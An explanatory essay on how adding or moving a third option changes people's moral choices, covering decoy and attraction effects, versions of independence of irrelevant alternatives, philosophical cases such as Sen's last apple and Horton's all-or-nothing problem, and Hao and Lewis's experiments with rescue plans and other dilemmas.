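# How the Options Offered Affect Ethical Choices

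## What it means for a choice to depend on the options offered

A person's choice between two courses of action can depend on what other options are offered. Adding a third option, or replacing it with a different one, sometimes changes how many people prefer the first to the second, even if almost nobody chooses the third. Psychologists and economists have studied these changes mostly in purchases and gambles. They matter in ethics too, because in many decisions about other people's welfare, the person deciding chooses from a short list that somebody else drew up.

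Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, gave psychology students decisions of this kind. In one, a hurricane has destroyed most of the houses in a small town, and the student must pick one of three rescue plans, treating the scientific estimates as exact. Plan A has a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people, and Plan B has a 30 percent chance of saving 33. The expected number of lives saved is almost the same (0.40 × 25 = 10 for A, 0.30 × 33 = 9.9 for B), so the choice between A and B depends on whether the chance of success matters more than the number of people saved if the plan succeeds.

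The third plan comes in two versions. One plan is "plainly worse" than another if it is no better in either its odds or the number of people it could save, and worse in at least one. In the first version, the third plan has a 40 percent chance of saving 22 people. This is plainly worse than A, which has the same odds of saving three more people, but not plainly worse than B, which has lower odds. In the second version, the third plan has a 25 percent chance of saving 33 people. This is plainly worse than B but not A, which would save eight fewer people if it worked. The expected number of lives saved is lower in both versions (8.8 and 8.25) than under A or B. Students mostly chose the same plan in both versions of such a problem, but some chose A in the first and B in the second.

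The option set, or menu, is the list of actions a person is offered or has in mind. The added plan is the decoy, the plan it is meant to help is the target, and the target's rival is the competitor. The target and competitor roles depend on the decoy, so A is the target in the first version and the competitor in the second, though A itself is the same.

Researchers often measure a decoy's effect by the relative share, which is the number of people who choose one option divided by the number who choose either of the two being compared. In an example with invented numbers, three groups of 100 people each see a different list.

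| Plans on the list | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third plan | Relative share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50 | 50 | – | 50% |
| A, B and "40% for 22 people" | 56 | 38 | 6 | 60% |
| A, B and "25% for 33 people" | 42 | 52 | 6 | 45% |

In the second row, the relative share of A is 56 / (56 + 38), or about 60 percent. The calculation leaves out the six people who took the decoy, because they chose neither A nor B. Hao and Lewis describe a version of this measure that counts choices of the target, whether that is A or B. Over the two lower rows, people chose the target in 56 + 52 = 108 of the 188 choices that went to A or B, or 57 percent. A share reliably above half points to an effect of the decoy. A's general popularity cannot produce it, because A is the target in only one of the two rows.

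### Three conditions with one name

Loosely stated, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the choice between two options not depend on which other options are present. At least three different conditions go by that name, and the same data can satisfy one and violate another.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated his version in 1959 for choices that are a matter of probability, where the same person might answer differently on different days. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of research on how people choose, write it as

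$$\frac{p(A \mid \{A,B\})}{p(B \mid \{A,B\})} = \frac{p(A \mid S)}{p(B \mid S)}$$

where *S* is any available set of options that includes both A and B. The ratio of the two probabilities has to stay constant whatever else is on the list. In the table it is 1 with two plans, about 1.5 with the first decoy and about 0.8 with the second, so (sampling error aside) those groups break Luce's condition.

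The constant ratio follows from Luce's choice axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the chance of choosing A from a long list equals the chance that the choice falls in a shorter list containing A, multiplied by the chance of choosing A when only the shorter list is offered. If the shorter list contains just A and B, dividing the equation for A by the equation for B cancels the common factor and leaves the constant ratio. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom amounts to giving each option a fixed weight and making its chance of being chosen proportional to that weight. With weights of 3 for A and 2 for B, 60% of choices go to A and 40% to B. Adding a third option with a weight of 5 reduces these shares to 30% and 20%, but the ratio is still three to two.

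According to Rieskamp and colleagues, psychologists more often test a weaker version, which allows the ratios to change but not the order. If people choose A over some third option at least as often as they choose B over it, that should remain true when a different option replaces the third.

The second condition concerns definite choices rather than probabilities. If a person picks an option from a list, the person should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called this property alpha. In the rescue case, suppose a student picks A when the decoy is worse than A, and B when the decoy is worse than B. Removing the decoy from either list leaves only A and B. Property alpha then requires the student to pick A from that pair because of the first choice, and B because of the second, so the student violates it whatever he or she would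 pick from A and B alone.

A student who regards A and B as equally good can pick either without being inconsistent, and a student could plausibly be indifferent between 10 expected lives and 9.9. A single switch by one person is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

The third condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, applies to procedures that turn many individuals' preferences into one ranking for the group. It requires that the group's comparison of two options be "fixed by individual preferences among just this pair", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*. If some members of a committee come to think less of C, but every member keeps the same opinion of A against B, the committee's ranking of A against B must not change. A procedure can violate this condition even when the list of options stays the same, and some familiar voting rules violate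 it.

Luce himself blurred the distinction in 1977 when he described his axiom as a probabilistic form of Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved an exact link, but their proof uses Arrow's consistency rule for a single chooser. When the chooser picks exactly one option from each list, that rule is the same as property alpha. The proof therefore connects Luce's condition with Sen's and does not address Arrow's condition on group rankings.

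### Regularity

Regularity is a weaker condition than Luce's. It requires only that adding an option never raise the share of people who choose an option already there. The new option may draw people away from the existing options in any proportion.

Luce's axiom implies regularity. Under the axiom, the chance of choosing A from the long list is the chance of choosing A from the short list multiplied by a probability, and multiplying by a probability cannot make a number larger. Regularity does not imply Luce's axiom, as we can see by adding numbers to an example from Rieskamp and colleagues. Of 100 car buyers, 50 care about comfort and buy an expensive car, and 50 care about price and buy a cheap one. When a second, similar cheap car becomes available, the price-minded buyers split evenly between the two cheap cars, 25 each, and the comfort-minded buyers still choose the expensive one. The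 ratio of the expensive car's buyers to the original cheap car's buyers rises from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's axiom. Neither original car's share has risen, so regularity holds, and no buyer has changed their mind about the two original cars.

Adding an option can change which option is most likely to be chosen without violating regularity. The economist Gerard Debreu imagined a music lover choosing between a recording of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy quartet. Suppose the probability of choosing the Beethoven is 60 percent and the Debussy 40 percent. If a second recording of the same symphony under another conductor is added, the probability might fall to 30 percent for each Beethoven recording and stay at 40 percent for the Debussy, which is now the most likely choice. Psychologists call this pattern the similarity effect, in which an option becomes less likely to be chosen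 because a similar option takes some of its share.

The rescue table is different, because A's share rises from 50 to 56 when a plan worse than A joins the list. No population of people with fixed rankings could produce that. If everyone ranks the plans once and for all and picks the highest on offer, a new plan can take supporters from A but has no way of giving A any. This is why a breach of regularity is stronger evidence that the list has altered people's comparisons than a breach of Luce's ratio is. (The review by Rieskamp and colleagues says that neither IIA nor regularity implies the other. That remark concerns the weaker, order-only version of IIA.)

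### Changes that look like an effect of the option set

The most common reason for a choice to change is that the preferred option is no longer available. Suppose the rescue list had also included a plan with a 90 percent chance of saving 24 people. Nearly everyone would choose it, and if it became unavailable they would have to choose A or B instead. This doesn't violate property alpha, which constrains people only while the option they picked is still on the list. IIA is violated when the ranking of the remaining options changes.

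Group figures don't always show whether anyone's ranking has changed. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 choose plan C, 30 choose A and 30 choose B. C is then withdrawn, and all 40 of its supporters have A as their second choice. A's share relative to B has risen from 50 to 70 percent, yet everyone has the same ranking as before. A decoy that hardly anyone wants mostly avoids this problem, because few people have to switch when it is withdrawn.

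Rewording an option does not change the set of options. "A 40 percent chance of saving 25 people" and "a 60 percent chance that all 25 die" describe the same plan, so a person who reacts differently to the two is responding to the description. The order of presentation can also affect choices when the options stay the same, for instance if people favour whatever comes first. Neither wording nor order can explain a switch from A to B in the rescue example, because all the plans have the same sentence form, and Hao and Lewis print A first, the decoy second and B last in both versions.

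### Two ways to run the experiment

The obvious way to test a decoy is to show some people two options and others the same two plus the decoy. This tests regularity directly, because regularity concerns how choices from a list compare with choices from a longer list that contains it. But adding the decoy also increases the number of options, which alone can change the results.

Careless answers alone can change the relative shares of plans A and B when a decoy is added, even if the decoy doesn't affect anyone's judgement of the two plans. Suppose 70 out of 100 people read the question properly, and 56 of them choose A and 14 choose B whatever else is on the list. The other 30 tick a box at random. With two boxes, the random answers add 15 to each plan, giving 71 for A and 29 for B. With three boxes, they add 10 to each option, giving 66 for A, 24 for B and 10 for the decoy. Among people who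 chose A or B, the share choosing A rises from 71 to 73 percent.

The alternative is to show three options every time and move the decoy, as in the rescue case. Random ticking then affects both lists equally and cancels out when they are compared. However, this design has no baseline without a decoy. If the relative share of A is 60 percent with one decoy and 45 percent with the other, the first decoy may have helped A, the second may have helped B, or both. Hao and Lewis included a control decoy that should favour neither A nor B because it is worse than both (a 30 percent chance of saving 22 people would be one).

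Moving the decoy can still reveal a breach of regularity in some cases. In the table, 56 percent choose A when A is the target, and 52 percent choose B when B is the target. Regularity would require at least 56 percent to choose A and at least 52 percent to choose B if only those two were offered, which is impossible because the shares would total at least 108 percent. When the two figures add up to less than 100 percent, a three-option experiment does not show whether regularity holds.

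Experimenters also have to decide whether the same people see both versions. If different groups see them, the experiment measures only the net difference. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A in the first version and 50 of 100 choose it in the second, where the decoy is meant to favour B and no one picks the decoy itself. Two different patterns could produce these same averages. The decoy might move ten people in a hundred from A to B while the rest have settled views. Or 30 might switch to B and 20 to A, in which case half the population is unsettled and the decoy makes switches to B only slightly more common than switches to A.

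Hao and Lewis gave each student both versions of ten problems, shuffled together, and sorted each pair of answers into one of four patterns: the same plan twice, the target twice, the competitor twice, or the decoy at least once. They then divided the number of target-twice pairs by the total number of target-twice and competitor-twice pairs. This gives 10/10 and 30/50 in the two imaginary populations, so the measure distinguishes them where the averages could not. Someone who is indifferent and tosses a coin between A and B each time will choose the target twice about as often as the competitor twice, giving a ratio near one half. The drawback of asking the same person twice is that a student who remembers answering "A" a few minutes earlier may simply repeat it.

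## When a moral verdict should change with the options available

Hao and Lewis call the switches between rescue plans a "prima facie" violation of rational choice, which leaves open whether a careful person could have a good reason to switch. The argument that no such reason exists has four premises, in which A and B are two courses of action and C is a third added to them.

1. Whether someone ought to choose A over B depends on the moral reasons for and against each, such as who would benefit, who would suffer and what anyone has promised.
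2. Those reasons are the same whether or not C is available.
3. Seeing C on the list tells the judge nothing new about A or B.
4. The reasons settle the comparison, so A and B are neither tied nor impossible to rank.

If all four premises are true, a judge whose verdict on A and B changes when C appears has made at least one mistake. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* calls a reversal a "clear bias" because one option cannot be both better and worse than another on the same scale. But it defines a reversal as a disagreement between two "normatively equivalent" ways of asking. Two lists are equivalent in that sense only if premises 2 and 3 hold, so most of the dispute is about those two.

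Premise 4 can also fail. A council member might think that neither a hospice nor a youth centre is the better use of a grant, but that the two aren't exactly equal either. The member could then choose the hospice from one list and the youth centre from another without either decision being wrong.

### Reasons that depend on what else is available

In Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample, a dinner guest would like the last apple in the basket but politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. This breaks property alpha, because the guest picks an apple when there are two but declines that same apple when the other is gone. The guest's behaviour still makes sense, because taking the last apple would leave none for anyone else. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without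 looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Something similar may happen in experiments on giving, where keeping all of one's own money can look less selfish when the rules also allow taking the other person's.

A defender of IIA can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never reversed anything. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) formalizes this reply by pairing each option with the list it comes from. Choosing an apple from one list counts as the same act as choosing it from another unless the two choices differ in some feature that the chooser's own standards refer to, and under this description the guest is consistent.

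Deciding which features may count is difficult. If every difference between lists counted, no option would appear on two lists and nobody could violate IIA. A student in the hurricane experiment could say that "plan A next to a plan worse than A" is a different option from "plan A next to a plan worse than B". To rule that out, we need a view about which features matter morally, as Sen had already said. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this and say their framework does not detract from his argument.

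In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a case about fairness in which an arbitrator divides a benefit between two people. To use invented numbers, suppose any split of 100 units is possible and the arbitrator gives each person 50, which is 50 less than the most either could have had. Then a new rule caps the first person's share at 50. The even split is still available, so property alpha requires the arbitrator to keep it. But the first person would now get the most they could, while the second would still get 50 less than their maximum. An arbitrator who thinks both should bear some disappointment might move to 33 and 67, which leaves each about a third below their maximum.

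Bhattacharyya and colleagues see nothing irrational in that move. One could object that the first person loses 17 units because of a cap that removed only splits the arbitrator had already rejected. Whether the move is fair depends on whether the best outcome someone could have had gives them a claim to more. People disagree about that, and pointing out that the arbitrator broke property alpha doesn't resolve the disagreement.

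The philosopher Frances Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility applies to more serious harms. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pushing a man into its path would stop it, but he would lose a leg. If the only alternative is to do nothing, pushing him seems wrong because it uses him to save others without his consent. Now suppose the agent could also permissibly turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill the same man. If the agent would otherwise turn it, the push becomes permissible under Kamm's principle, because the man loses a leg instead of his life.

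The extra option matters here because it changes what the man can complain about. It would not help to add a side track with a different person on it, since pushing the man would then do him no favour. Nor is it enough that the agent could turn the trolley. If the agent would never actually do so, the man's real alternative to losing a leg is walking away unhurt, and his complaint is as strong as before. (Peter Unger used extra options in trolley problems for another purpose, to argue that people's reactions to the two-option versions are distorted.)

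### The all-or-nothing problem

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child but lose both arms, or save both children but lose both arms.

Horton finds it plausible that doing nothing is permissible, because losing one's arms is an enormous sacrifice, and that saving only one child is wrong, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. He adds a principle that also seems safe, that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save just one. By this argument, a bystander who dislikes one of the children and will not save both, but is willing to give up their arms for the other, ought to let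 both die.

The three options have the same structure as the rescue plans. "Save one" is plainly worse than "save both", because the bystander loses their arms either way and "save both" saves another child. "Save one" isn't plainly worse than "do nothing", which lets the bystander keep their arms. So "save one" is a decoy, with "save both" as the target and "do nothing" as the competitor.

In an attraction effect, though, the decoy changes how people compare the other two options, whereas here the verdict on the decoy itself, "save one", changes. If "do nothing" and "save one" are the only options, both are permissible, and saving the child is heroic. Once "save both" is available, saving one becomes wrong. This change violates a condition from economics called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, if "save one" is at least as acceptable as "do nothing" on one list, it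 can't be less acceptable on another. The change is consistent with property alpha, a weaker condition, because everything permissible on the longer list is still permissible on the shorter one.

Horton's own solution depends on what the bystander is willing to do. People who are unwilling to lose their arms may do nothing. But people who are willing to lose them for one child can't use the loss as an excuse for leaving the other, so they ought to save both. If they aren't going to save both, they ought to save one. This comes close to a moral version of the attraction effect, because being willing to take the decoy (saving one) makes the target (saving both) obligatory rather than optional. But the option of saving one changes nothing for a bystander who would not give up their arms for anyone.

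In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for this solution. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view they were obliged to, and no such sacrifice goes beyond duty. Second, the view implies that if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to make the sacrifice acted wrongly, while the one who was never willing did nothing wrong. It seems odd for morality to demand less of the more selfish person.

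Pummer keeps both of Horton's original claims but rejects the principle that connects them. He imagines two buttons, one that saves a hundred children and another that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Whoever presses either button dies in agony on red-hot coals. It is permissible to press neither, but wrong to press the first, because doing so needlessly lets another child lose a foot. Horton's principle then seems to imply that someone who isn't going to press the second button ought to let a hundred children die, which is absurd.

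Pummer instead proposes a conditional permission. If you are not going to save everyone you could, you may still save the hundred, or the one child in Horton's case. Saving one child is wrong only because saving both would be better and require no further sacrifice. That is no reason to do nothing, which would be even worse for the children. I think this resolves the paradox, though it requires us to accept that an act can be wrong and still be permissible given what else the person won't do.

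Other replies are more precise about the permission to refuse. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that it protects only the bystander's interest in keeping their arms, so anyone who gives up that interest has a duty to save both children. Edward (2022), in *The flowchart solution to the all-or-nothing problem*, replaces the three options with two successive choices: whether to attempt a rescue, and then how many to save. This fits a rescuer who is already in a boat beside two drowning children, but it fits Pummer's buttons less well, because the person pressing them never reaches a point where they have made the sacrifice and still have to choose.

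None of these replies restores independence, because under all of them saving one child is still fine when no one could save more, but wrong when the same sacrifice would save two. Donors face a milder version of the problem when one of two charities would save more lives with the same gift.

### Options as evidence

In Luce and Raiffa's other example, a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant can have fish or steak, and orders fish. When the waiter comes back to say that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the diner switches to steak. The diner doesn't want either of the new dishes, but has found that only good restaurants serve them, and trusts a good restaurant to cook steak well.

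Sen has a case like this about people. Someone accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to a hot drink, but decides to go home when the acquaintance also offers illegal drugs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these examples from the apple. Unlike "Don't take the last one", which makes no sense without reference to what is in the basket, "Order steak only from a good kitchen" makes sense without reference to the menu. The menu matters only because the diner doesn't know how good the kitchen is, and a diner who already knew would have no reason to switch.

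Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this kind of inference in *Options as Information* (2014). Participants set salaries for applicants to a job that involved an unfamiliar programming language. One had written 10 programs in the language and had good grades, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered more to the applicant with 70 programs. Among people who saw only one applicant, the one with 10 programs got higher offers.

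The participants also estimated how many programs applicants typically write, and their estimates depended heavily on which applicants they had seen. Sher and McKenzie then gave these estimates as background information to new participants, who each judged a single applicant. The same reversal appeared, so the differing estimates were enough to produce it. This experiment compared seeing one applicant with seeing two and did not add a decoy. But Drazen Prelec and colleagues had found in 1997 that similar inferences explain at least part of the attraction and compromise effects.

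A donor could reason the same way. Suppose a health programme prevents the loss of 400 "disability-adjusted life years", a measure of illness and early death that is new to the donor. Seeing a second programme that prevents the loss of 90 gives the donor some evidence that 400 is a lot. The strength of that evidence depends on how the second programme got onto the list. Durkin, Caglar and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining Choice Behavior*, propose that people assume someone selected the options on purpose. If a fundraiser picked the weak programme to make the other look good, the donor learns something about the fundraiser but very little about health programmes.

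### Reversals from imprecise calculation

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a decoy can be informative even when the list states every number. They model a person who wants the option with the highest expected value but makes errors in calculating it. The person can more reliably see which option is higher on each feature. Making the best use of both kinds of information sometimes produces preference reversals.

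The rescue plans show why. Suppose a judge can't multiply and sees only how the plans rank on each feature. A has the better odds and B could save more people, so each is first on one feature and second on the other. Now add a plan with a 35 percent chance of saving 22 people, which is worse than A on both features. A is still first on odds and second on numbers. B is still first on numbers but drops to third on odds.

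If the two features are unrelated and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the higher of two random values averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. With three values, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Plans on the list | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Expected value of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22 | – |
| A, B and the decoy | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.38 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.13 |

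A judge who knows only the order should be indifferent between A and B at first, and should prefer A once the decoy appears. The order adds nothing for a judge who can calculate precisely, and the model predicted no reversals when Howes and colleagues set the calculation errors to zero. With errors, a simulated chooser who used both the order and the calculations did better than one who used calculation alone. The researchers also fitted the model to Douglas Wedell's earlier experiment on gambles. It closely matched the rates of reversal and correctly predicted no effect for a decoy that was worse than both other gambles on one feature. But when they fitted it only to switches in the opposite direction, it predicted larger attraction effects than people had shown.

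The main objection is that the order is informative only if the options are something like a random sample. Real shortlists often aren't, because people discard proposals that are worse in every respect, and the remaining ones tend to be good on one feature and bad on another. The model still predicts attraction effects for such lists until the correlation between the two features falls below about −0.9. But it doesn't cover a list that someone has designed to persuade. An official can add a plan slightly worse than the one they want chosen, and the judge then learns from the order which plan the official prefers.

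A further problem in ethics is that the model assumes the person is trying to estimate a correct answer, the expected value. Someone torn between A and B may have calculated both expected values correctly and still be unsure whether better odds matter more than a larger number of people. A plan to save 22 people doesn't help them answer that question.

### A test for changes of verdict

A change of verdict is defensible if the added option changes the reasons for or against the other options, or if it is evidence about them. The person judging should be able to say what the new reason or information is and why it favours the option that gained. If adding C moves the verdict from B to A, "A is better than C" isn't enough to justify the change, because that was never in dispute and gives no reason to prefer A to B.

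Another useful test is to imagine showing the judge the extra option and then withdrawing it. If the waiter returns to say that the frog's legs and snails have run out, the diner should still order steak, because the kitchen is still as good. If another guest takes the second apple, the polite guest should go back to taking nothing. A changed verdict should stand if the withdrawn option supplied evidence for it, but not if the reason for the change depended on that option being available. For a judge who is bad at arithmetic, the equivalent test is to provide a calculator and see whether the decoy still affects the verdict.

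The switches in the hurricane experiment fail the test. Adding a decoy plan that would save 22 people gives nobody in the town a stronger claim to rescue. Students also learn nothing about A or B from it, because they already had exact figures for both plans and the arithmetic is easy. A student who considers A and B tied may use the decoy to break the tie, but can't offer it as a reason for choosing A's better odds over the larger number of people B might save.

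## Clearly inferior options: the attraction effect in choices about lives, policies and donations

The switches in the hurricane experiment are an example of the attraction effect, in which option A gains support when a third option is added that is worse than A but not clearly worse than A's rival, B. Most theories of what causes the effect come from research on product choices.

### The discovery in consumer choices

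In 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, disproved it with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each product had just two features, such as price and quality. (The psychologist Tadeusz Tyszka had already studied the effect in 1977, according to Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019), in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie*, a Polish review whose title means roughly "irrelevant alternatives matter".)

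The researchers tried several kinds of decoy. A range decoy matches the target on its strong feature but is even weaker on its weak one, which widens the range of values on that feature. A frequency decoy matches the target on its weak feature and falls between the target and the competitor on its strong one, which adds a value within the existing range. A range-frequency decoy is weaker than the target on both features and has both effects.

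| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 | Average gain for the target in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | – |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | – |
| Range decoy | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range decoy | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Frequency decoy | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Range-frequency decoy | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

The beers are examples, and the gains are averages over different products. A decoy raised the target's share by about nine percentage points, though only 2 percent of choices went to the decoy itself. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent when a range decoy was added. The average gain was 16 points for televisions but only 2 for lotteries. Lotteries are the products most like the rescue plans, because they combine a chance of winning with the size of a prize.

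Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Comparing each student's two answers showed a smaller effect. The target's share was 56 percent with a decoy and 53 percent without. Huber and colleagues think some students repeated their earlier answers. Many others changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the decoy. Of the 109 switches between target and competitor, 69 were in the direction of an attraction effect and 40 in the opposite direction.

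### Why a worse option might help a better one

A decoy might change how large a difference looks. Plan A saves 25 people and plan B saves 33, so when they are the only options, B's lead of eight people covers the whole range. Adding a plan that saves 22 people widens the range to 11, and B's lead then covers only eight-elevenths of it. Someone who judges differences against the range would now see B's advantage as smaller and be more likely to choose A. However, this explanation predicts that a more extreme range decoy will have a larger effect, and Huber and colleagues did not find this. In a laboratory experiment on risky choices with real incentives, Castillo found a separate effect of range that worked against the attraction effect.

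A related explanation is that the decoy changes which feature people attend to. When two of the three plans have a 40 percent chance of success, those good odds may come to mind more easily and so count for more. *Social Decoys* (Chang and Cikara, 2018) draws on a model in which people consider features one at a time and more often consider those that several options share.

The decoy may also give people a reason to choose A. Someone torn between A and B has an argument for each and no obvious way to weigh them. Once the decoy appears, the fact that A is better than it seems to count in A's favour, and there is no similar argument for B. This explanation requires people to notice that the decoy is worse than A. Frequency and range decoys are each worse on just one feature, so they should be equally easy to recognise as worse than A, yet frequency decoys were significantly less effective.

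Finally, people might compare the plans two at a time, as in a tournament. A and B draw, because A has better odds and B could save more people. The decoy ("40 percent for 22 people") draws with B for the same reason. But A beats the decoy, because it has the same odds and could save more people. A is the only plan with a win, so a person who picks the plan with the most wins will pick A. In another version, a person who happens to compare B with the decoy first may prefer the decoy's better odds, discard B and never compare it with A. *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* supports the general idea with four experiments, in which the effect weakened when the decoy was no easier to compare with the target than with the competitor.

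Castillo concluded that none of the existing explanations fully accounts for the effect. These explanations imply different mistakes in a moral choice. If the decoy changes how large differences look, eight lives seem to matter less once it is added. If people instead compare options in pairs, as in a tournament, they may never weigh better odds against more lives.

### Rescue plans

Hao and Lewis made their rescue plans by taking the gambles from Wedell's 1991 experiment and replacing dollars with people. They gave the rescue plans to 51 students and the original gambles to another 150.

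The reversal share in the table is the number of target-twice pairs of answers divided by the total number of target-twice and competitor-twice pairs. A share of 0.5 would mean no effect.

| Reversal share | Decoy worse than the target on one feature | Decoy worse on both features | Control decoy, worse than both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedell's gambles (1991) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| The same gambles, 150 students | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
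| Rescue plans, 51 students | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The reversal share of 0.84 is calculated only from pairs in which students switched plans, and in most pairs they chose the same plan both times. With decoys that were worse on one feature, students chose the target twice in 34 of 279 pairs, or 12 percent. A share of 0.84 implies that they chose the competitor twice in only six or seven, so the figure is based on about 40 pairs. Even so, Hao and Lewis estimate with 95 percent probability that the underlying share is between 0.73 and 0.90. The same interval for control decoys is 0.18 to 0.58, which includes 0.5.

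Some of the paper's figures conflict. The appendix lists 19 reversals in 109 pairs with control decoys, a higher rate than for any other decoy, but the text says that control decoys produced the fewest reversals. The figures also conflict on whether people switch more when lives are at stake than when money is. The appendix counts, excluding control decoys, show reversals in 13 percent of pairs for the rescue plans and 20 percent for the gambles, but a direct comparison of the two experiments gives averages of 20 percent for the rescue plans and 15 percent for the gambles. The experiment is good evidence that decoys can affect choices about lives, but not that they affect them more than choices about money.

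Among students who saw the gambles, those who switched toward the target more often also chose bets with a higher expected value. Hao and Lewis note that this fits the view of Howes and colleagues that switching can be part of a good strategy for people who calculate imprecisely. A simpler explanation is that careless students pick more decoys, which would tend to lower their scores on both measures. A and B have nearly the same expected value, so picking decoys is the main way to do badly, and a pair in which the student picked a decoy can't count as a switch toward the target. There was no such relationship among students who saw the rescue plans, perhaps because nearly all of them scored close to the maximum.

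### Dilemmas without a common scale

A student could treat the rescue plans as arithmetic and ignore the people. To make this harder, Hao and Lewis wrote new scenarios, most of which had at least one feature without a number. In one, a sheriff with an overcrowded jail must release one of three robbers, who differ in their motives and in how likely they are to reoffend. In another version, they differ in their motives and in the ages of their victims. In a third scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the person controlling it must choose between a more serious injury to a pedestrian and a more probable one. Participants also chose between faster and cleaner vehicles for an emergency delivery of medical supplies, and between cheaper products and products from companies that treated their workers better.

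In Experiment 2, 475 American adults saw each scenario twice, on different days. The decoy was moved between viewings, so the target in one was the competitor in the other. When the decoy was worse than the target on one feature, people chose the target both times in 22 percent of pairs and the competitor both times in 15 percent. When it was worse on both features, both figures were 23 percent, so there was no overall attraction effect. In 50 to 56 percent of pairs, people chose the same option on both days.

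Experiment 3 had 456 participants. Hao and Lewis widened the differences in price and victims' ages, added 16 filler scenarios and showed both versions of each scenario in one session. This time, people chose the same option in both versions in about 80 percent of pairs. They chose the target twice in 9 or 10 percent of pairs, depending on the type of decoy, and the competitor twice in 4 or 5 percent.

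| Reversal share by scenario | Exp. 2, decoy worse on one feature | Exp. 2, worse on both | Exp. 3, worse on one feature | Exp. 3, worse on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable injury | 0.79 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Jail: motive or reoffending | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Jail: motive or victim's age | 0.54 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Rescue plan | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Emergency delivery | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
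| Laptop: price or workers' treatment | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Boots: price or workers' treatment | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

When the decoy was worse on one feature, the injury, rescue and delivery scenarios produced clear effects in both experiments. The first jail scenario did so only in Experiment 2, and the laptop and boots only in Experiment 3.

The high shares in the last two columns come from the minority of people who switched. Subtracting switches toward the competitor from switches toward the target gives a net movement of roughly five people in a hundred in Experiment 3. In Experiment 2, it was about seven in a hundred or none, depending on the type of decoy. In both experiments, people's overall choices showed an attraction effect the first time they saw a scenario but not the second. Hao and Lewis suggest that the effect was absent the second time because people remembered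 their earlier answers.

Before Experiment 3, some participants read an explanation of what it means for one option to be plainly worse than another, and were told that some scenarios would contain such a pair. This made no difference to the results. If decoys work by giving people a reason for their choice, we might expect pointing out the inferior option to strengthen the effect. But people may have forgotten the explanation during the long series of questions that followed. It also didn't warn them that an inferior option could influence their choice between the other two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a warning would help.

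### When the decoy fails

A decoy has little effect when people already have a clear favourite. In the jail scenario about victims' ages, participants in Experiment 2 overwhelmingly wanted to release a man who had robbed a teenager to buy medicine for his sick child, and moving the decoy changed few of their answers. Sternthal proposes in *Explaining the Attraction Effect* that the effect arises when it is unclear which option to choose.

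Hao and Lewis suggest that the laptop and boots scenarios failed in Experiment 2 for a similar reason. The prices may have been too close together, so people paid attention mainly to how the companies treated their workers. The reversal shares rose well above half after the researchers widened the price differences.

However, a clear favourite can't fully explain the results for the boots. It reduces the number of people who switch, but it doesn't make switches in one direction more common than in the other. Suppose everyone has a 90 percent chance of choosing A, wherever the decoy is. The chance of choosing the target twice is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and so is the chance of choosing the competitor twice, so the reversal share should still be 0.5. For the boots it was 0.24, or about three switches toward the competitor for every switch toward the target, so the decoy seems to have made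 people less likely to choose the target.

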